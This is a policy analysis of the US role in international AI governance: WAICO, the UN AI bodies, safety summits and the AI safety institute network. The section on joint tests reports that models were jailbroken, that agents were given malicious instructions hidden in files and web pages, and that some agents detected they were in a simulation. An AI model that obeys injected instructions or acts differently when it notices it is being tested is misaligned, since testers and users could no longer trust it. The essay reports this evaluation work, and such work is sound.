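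The first signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

By November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement and that the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank attracted far more members, but it could offer them loans, while WAICO has yet to show what its members will receive.

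### Does WAICO fill a gap or compete with the UN?

WAICO could fill a gap in the UN's work. The Assembly told the panel and the dialogue to help with capacity-building but gave them no money to train officials or buy computers. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported a global fund for AI in their Geneva speeches, but it is still only a proposal. A Chinese-led organisation that paid for training and computers would be useful to many governments. They would need this help just as much if the United States had voted for the panel, though American money for the fund would reduce the need.

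China seems unlikely to pay for much through WAICO. Experts in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw no clear commitments in it and thought it was largely for show. They also said that few African countries had joined, although ten of the first 29 countries to join were African. They thought China had helped other countries build capacity more through open-source models than through diplomacy. A government ministry can download a Chinese model whether or not its country has joined WAICO, and it may come to depend on Chinese technology as a result.

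So far, governments have treated WAICO as an addition to the UN bodies. China voted for the UN panel, and Indonesia and Pakistan praised the UN dialogue nine days before they signed the Shanghai agreement. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing, which gave the new organisation some of the UN's prestige.

WAICO could compete with older bodies by writing different standards, or its members could use it to agree on common positions before UN negotiations. The second seems more likely in the near term because it requires little money or expertise. The United States and other democracies used the Freedom Online Coalition to prepare similarly until Washington left in January 2026. If WAICO's members arrive in New York in May 2027 with a joint text and the democracies do not, China could gain influence over the UN's common understandings without holding any UN post.

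The United States also leads a group of its own, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 and aims to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and critical minerals. It had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement on AI and economic growth. At that summit Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, rejected a global framework for AI and urged governments to see the technology as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

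Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so at least one government sees no need to choose between them. The experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues questioned what Pax Silica offers, since it has no public roadmap. They also reported that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American AI after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Market power gives the United States influence outside the UN, but its partners may trust it less if they think Washington could cut off their access.

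### Should the United States take part?

The first argument for staying out is that the two UN bodies can do little, because the panel can't prescribe policy and the dialogue can't make rules. Most of the leading AI companies are also American, and they can speak for themselves. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026) reports that Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, addressed the Geneva meeting.

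Full American participation might also give the bodies more authority. If American diplomats helped to write the non-binding common understandings of 2027, other governments could later quote the text against American policy. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes an administration reluctant to give international bodies authority over standards that Russia and China could influence. At the ITU, the same administration treats Chinese influence as a reason to attend. The two positions are compatible if it thinks it should compete for influence in an established agency but keep a new one weak.

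The panel has gained legitimacy without American support. The Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with nearly all of America's main allies in favour. Washington also gave the dialogue some recognition by sending Strickland to Geneva, but did little to influence its results.

The practical case for taking part is strongest for the 2027 consultations. Governments have no earlier UN text of this kind to work from, so the first draft could matter a lot. European diplomats would probably resist Chinese or Russian language that weakened human rights, as they did at UNESCO. They would have less reason to resist language that favoured European-style regulation of American companies. If the United States stays away from the drafting, it may lose more influence to its allies than to China.

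American cooperation would also make the panel's work more useful. Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told the Geneva meeting that AI companies know far more than governments about how capable and safe their systems are. Much of that information is in the United States. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' account agreed that any international forum would be more likely to make progress with American engagement, and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing cooperated. On this view, if the United States stays away, the UN's AI bodies are more likely to be weak than to be dominated by China.

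The United States can still change course easily. It still has its seat in the Assembly, and its vote against the panel's members doesn't bar it from the New York consultations. The State Department already sees value in working with other countries on AI's "real-world harms". American negotiators could press for a text that covers only those harms, and could refuse to endorse the result if other governments insisted on more.

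## AI safety summits and the network of AI safety institutes

When the United States voted against the UN's AI panel, it still belonged to a smaller group whose ten members compare ways of testing AI models. That group grew out of a series of AI summits that began in Britain in November 2023, as did the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research on AI's risks. The declarations, reports and test methods from this process are not binding, so they matter only if governments and companies use them.

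### Who takes part

At each summit, the host government drafts a declaration, negotiates it with other governments and invites them to sign. For the International AI Safety Report, governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the researchers who write it decide what it contains. Yoshua Bengio leads these researchers and also co-chairs the UN panel.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study how to improve those tests. TIME traces the first two to the 2023 summit, where Britain and the United States each announced one. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, launched the network of institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that Kenya took the final place in the network, although Italy and Germany had signed its founding statement. The other members are Australia,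 Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members look for consensus and publish any unresolved disagreement as an open question.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed |
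| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Backed | Backed |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Did not back | Backed |
| Network of institutes | Founding member | Never a member |

The Paris summit comes closest to fitting the old warning that American absence hands influence to rivals, because China signed the summit's statement and the United States did not. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. Britain also refused to sign, but its objection was that the statement was too vague about global governance and included too little about national security. About 60 governments signed, including Japan, Canada and India. The statement's main themes, inclusive and sustainable AI, were those of the French hosts, and nothing in it was distinctively Chinese.

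A year later in New Delhi, the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, while Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the same summit. These positions are compatible because the declaration did not commit its endorsers to anything.

The second safety report is a slightly better test, because China backed it and the United States did not. But Bengio's team still controlled the text, and the report seems to have influenced China more clearly than China influenced it. Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law.

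### The American institute since 2024

The United States was the first chair of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and hosted its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. A U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet lists more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images, and a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI. In its mission statement, the network planned to align its members' research, testing and guidance.

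In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to help industry develop voluntary standards. Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In December the network dropped "safety" from its name too. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

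CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed these changes. Two months later, its parent agency, NIST, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part because it wanted technical practices that would promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The administration gives much the same reason for staying in the ITU. The United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

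The American institute has weakened, though. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a new director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

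In the autumn the institute was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, said the White House was planning to take three of the institute's senior officials. In November, ABC News reported that the institute's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the institute more attention and money, while critics feared political interference with its findings.

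The United States has therefore participated less without formally leaving. A country can keep its seat in a technical body but have few people available to do the work.

### The three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each institute did in them.

| Test | Leaders | What they tested | Languages | American role |
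|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | One model's answers to maths, reading and general knowledge questions | 14 | Co-leader |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; Britain for cybersecurity | Two models' responses to harmful requests | 10 | Comments on the cybersecurity analysis |
| July 2025 | Singapore; Britain for cybersecurity | AI agents' handling of fraud, private data and hacking tasks | 9 | None |

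In the first test, the three leading institutes checked whether they would get the same results from the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore initially measured a score of 89.9 percent and the United States 96.4 percent. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to differences in how the software read the model's answers and how long those answers could be. After the teams compared code and corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

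On a reading test, the choice of instructions mattered more. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the American team had it reason step by step and gave it more detailed instructions. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's simpler instructions and 73.3 with Britain's. If a buyer had required a score of 80, the model would have passed the American version of the test and failed the other two.

For the second test, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on Mistral Large, a French model, and Google's Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. The models were best at resisting requests to violate intellectual property and worst at resisting "jailbreaks", which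 are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

Human reviewers also checked another AI model's judgement of the answers. Adan and colleagues report that the reviewers disagreed with the model most often in Japanese, on 18.9 percent of answers, and in Telugu, on 15 percent. Automatic scoring can therefore go wrong in languages with plenty of training text, such as Japanese, as well as in low-resource languages, which have little.

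The third test covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In each language the agents faced 156 tasks, some plainly criminal and others innocent but with a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted an agent as safe if it refused the criminal tasks and completed the innocent ones without doing harm. One model was safe 33 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the language, and the other 14 to 35 percent.

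Some failures show incompetence more than danger, because the agents often could not finish harmless tasks. Translators also introduced errors into the tools, and some agents detected that they were in a simulation. The AI judges' ratings differed from those of human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, and the judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The pass rates are therefore rough, but the test showed that methods designed for chatbots don't transfer easily to agents.

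In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two models on two sets of hacking exercises, changing one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could use hardly helped, even though one model had used up its allowance in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder set. Making more than five attempts at each task added little certainty to the results. An institute with a small budget could use these findings to run cheaper tests.

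### What changed as the Americans did less

The second and third tests were more ambitious than the first, and the Americans had almost no part in them. Britain and Singapore led more of the work. The network would probably have attempted harder tests anyway, because the first was a trial run that the teams carried out in about two months, so we can't conclude that American absence improved the work. But the Americans clearly weren't essential to this kind of project.

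Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025. American absence doesn't explain the gap very well, since the most demanding test went ahead without the Americans. The members seem to have turned from testing to writing guidance. In February 2026 they published a list of agreed points, including that evaluators should state the purpose of a test, describe their methods and report how uncertain the results are. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced a fuller document that July, on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best.

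The United States appears to have had considerable influence on this guidance. NIST says the February list reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guide to automated testing. NIST has an obvious interest in saying so, but the British institute also writes that the July document builds on existing guidance, "most notably NIST AI 800-2", the same guide. Even in the July 2025 test, which had no American participants, the cybersecurity teams used CAISI's code for the harder set of exercises.

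The United States thus gave up its role in running the tests but still supplied text and code that others used. This fits the seven-member example, in which controlling the draft could matter more than having a vote. Comparing the American guide more closely with the network's document would show how much of the guide's wording survived.

The network's focus also moved toward American preferences. Before the network first met, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to agree on safety frameworks, the plans companies write for handling dangerous capabilities. The published guidance instead covers measurement, which suits an administration that prefers voluntary technical standards to safety rules. Britain had made a similar shift from safety to security, so the United States may not have had to push hard for the change.

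China gained nothing visible from this. It isn't a member of the network, so it could not take over the American role in the tests, and American partners did so instead. The United States risks losing influence gradually as earlier work goes out of date. The network plans to write guidance on AI agents next, and if the American institute has no published draft to offer by then, Britain or Singapore will probably write the first version.

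### Access to the models

Anyone can pay to use a finished AI product and test how it behaves. But testers usually need the developer's cooperation to find out what the underlying model could do if someone got around its safeguards, or to test it before release, and most of the leading developers are American.

Adan and colleagues describe testing with little of this cooperation. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, built a benchmark called Uhura and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. The researchers could see only each model's inputs and outputs, and the companies could have ended their access. Five other African projects ran their own benchmarks, and none documented access to a company's proprietary models before release. Such tests produce evidence after the developer has decided to release the model.

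A government that had to rely on the same public services would have a similar problem. If it tested a model's hacking ability, it might get many refusals and learn little about what the model could do.

The three joint tests needed no early access and relied mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is one reason the tests could continue without the Americans. To test the most capable models together, the network would need access that only a few companies can give.

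Those companies can deal with foreign governments directly. When Australia left the International Bauxite Association, the association lost Australia's mines too, but if the United States left the network, OpenAI could still let British officials test its models. It would have reasons to, such as reassuring customers and regulators. An American exit would therefore do less harm than the concentration of AI companies in the United States might suggest, as long as the US government allowed the cooperation to continue.

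That condition may not hold. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that government action took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The same month, Trump signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the American government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, while CAISI's parent agency only advises.

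CAISI had its own testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is unclear whether the new arrangement will use them. The White House completed the voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). American officials may therefore learn a good deal about new models through channels that other members of the network do not see.

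### What China could offer instead

China can't offer anyone early access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. It could arrange early access to Chinese models, which would be useful to countries that rely on them. But those countries would learn less about the most advanced capabilities, because the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones.

Chinese developers, however, release the strongest open-weight models. A government with enough computing power can download one, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes, without asking the Chinese government or the developer. The American institute did this in 2025 with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. So open weights make testers less dependent on American companies without making them equally dependent on China.

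They may still increase Chinese influence indirectly. If a country's ministries and companies build their systems on Chinese models, its testers will develop methods that suit those models. They might then find it convenient to join the effort that a Chinese research institute launched in Geneva in July 2026 to pool test methods. Experts cited by Tanner and colleagues said several firms were turning to Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable. An interruption like the one in June gives customers another reason to switch, whether or not American officials attend the network's meetings.

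This independence has limits. A developer can stop publishing the weights of its new models, and the same experts saw Chinese companies moving toward staged releases under commercial pressure. An institute that tested only open models would also get later warnings. It would probably see a new hacking ability, for example, months after the ability first appeared in an American model.

### Arguments for and against taking part

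Supporters of American participation can point to the first joint test, in which small choices about method changed the results by several points. A method is also hard to change once other institutes have built their tools around it. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the July 2025 test, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring rules. A country that only comments on a draft has less influence over what a test measures.

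These choices could eventually bind American companies. One of the network's members, the EU AI Office, enforces the parts of Europe's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It ran its own hacking tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). If it later uses the network's methods to decide whether companies have managed their risks properly, American companies will have to meet a standard that American officials could have helped to write. This is perhaps the most likely way for the network's voluntary work to gain legal force.

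Members also learn things that would be hard to find out alone. In the first test, the American team found that Llama did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English, but the team had given the model worked examples only in English. Later tests used native speakers from other institutes. The United States can read the published results without taking part, so membership is useful more for the private discussions, such as the weekly calls in which the first three teams traced their errors. Joint work also helps allies interpret one another's warnings. American officials will act faster on a British report of a dangerous ability if they already know how the British test works.

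Opponents worry that shared tests will become the basis for shared restrictions. That concern is reasonable, since the EU AI Office offers a route from one to the other, but staying away wouldn't stop European officials from adopting the methods. The Trump administration also needs reliable tests for its own policy. In September 2026 it asked leading AI companies to practise "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported, but it hasn't said how it will check that they do.

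Secrecy is a more serious objection. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals or a hostile government do the same. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what to share among the issues members haven't resolved, and the Canadian institute has since proposed being open about methods while withholding dangerous details. The joint tests reduced the risk by using public exercises, and the July 2025 report doesn't name the models. Reducing the risk would be harder with unreleased American models, whose developers also have commercial secrets to protect. The United States could share its methods with the whole network and its most sensitive results only with Britain or a few other allies.

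Staff time may be the most practical objection. Adan and colleagues count 12 people from Singapore, 11 from Britain and 14 from Australia credited in the July 2025 report. An institute with $10 million a year and several senior vacancies would struggle to spare that many. But a smaller contribution can still be useful. The EU AI Office had only four people credited and still ran its own tests. The Americans could do something similar, or focus on drafting the guidance on agents, where a few specialists might have a large effect.

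The American institute's silence about its tests weakens all the arguments for membership. In February 2026 it and the other members endorsed transparent tests that outsiders can repeat. If it no longer publishes its own tests, other members will find it harder to use its work and may be less willing to share theirs.

### Should China join?

The case for including China rests partly on its open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall the copies if testers later find a serious danger. A network without China, which produces the most capable of these models, has no direct way to ask Chinese developers for tests before release or to agree with China on what to do if a dangerous model is released. Experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion named responses to incidents involving open-weight models as one subject on which the United States and China might cooperate.

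China also has an organisation that could represent it, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several Chinese research institutions formed in February 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. China's support for the International AI Safety Report, and its use of the report's categories in law, suggest that at least some of its officials take AI safety seriously. But the experts disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would act on catastrophic risks before seeing evidence of far more advanced AI.

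The objections are strongest for tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons, because better methods for finding out what a model can do also make it easier to get the model to do it. The United States would be unlikely to share such methods with China, and American companies might stop giving the British institute access if they thought the results would reach China. Full membership for China could therefore deprive the network of the cooperation it most needs. It would also conflict with the American institute's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence, and could give the United States a reason to leave.

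China could take part in less sensitive work without becoming a member. The second joint test would have been a good place to start, because the institutes tested models in Mandarin and Cantonese without a Chinese partner, and both the prompts and the models were publicly available. Chinese researchers could have checked the translations and run the same tests on their own models. If the network invited them to do this in its next test, while American officials were still taking part, it could see whether Chinese participation changed the methods before deciding on more ambitious cooperation.
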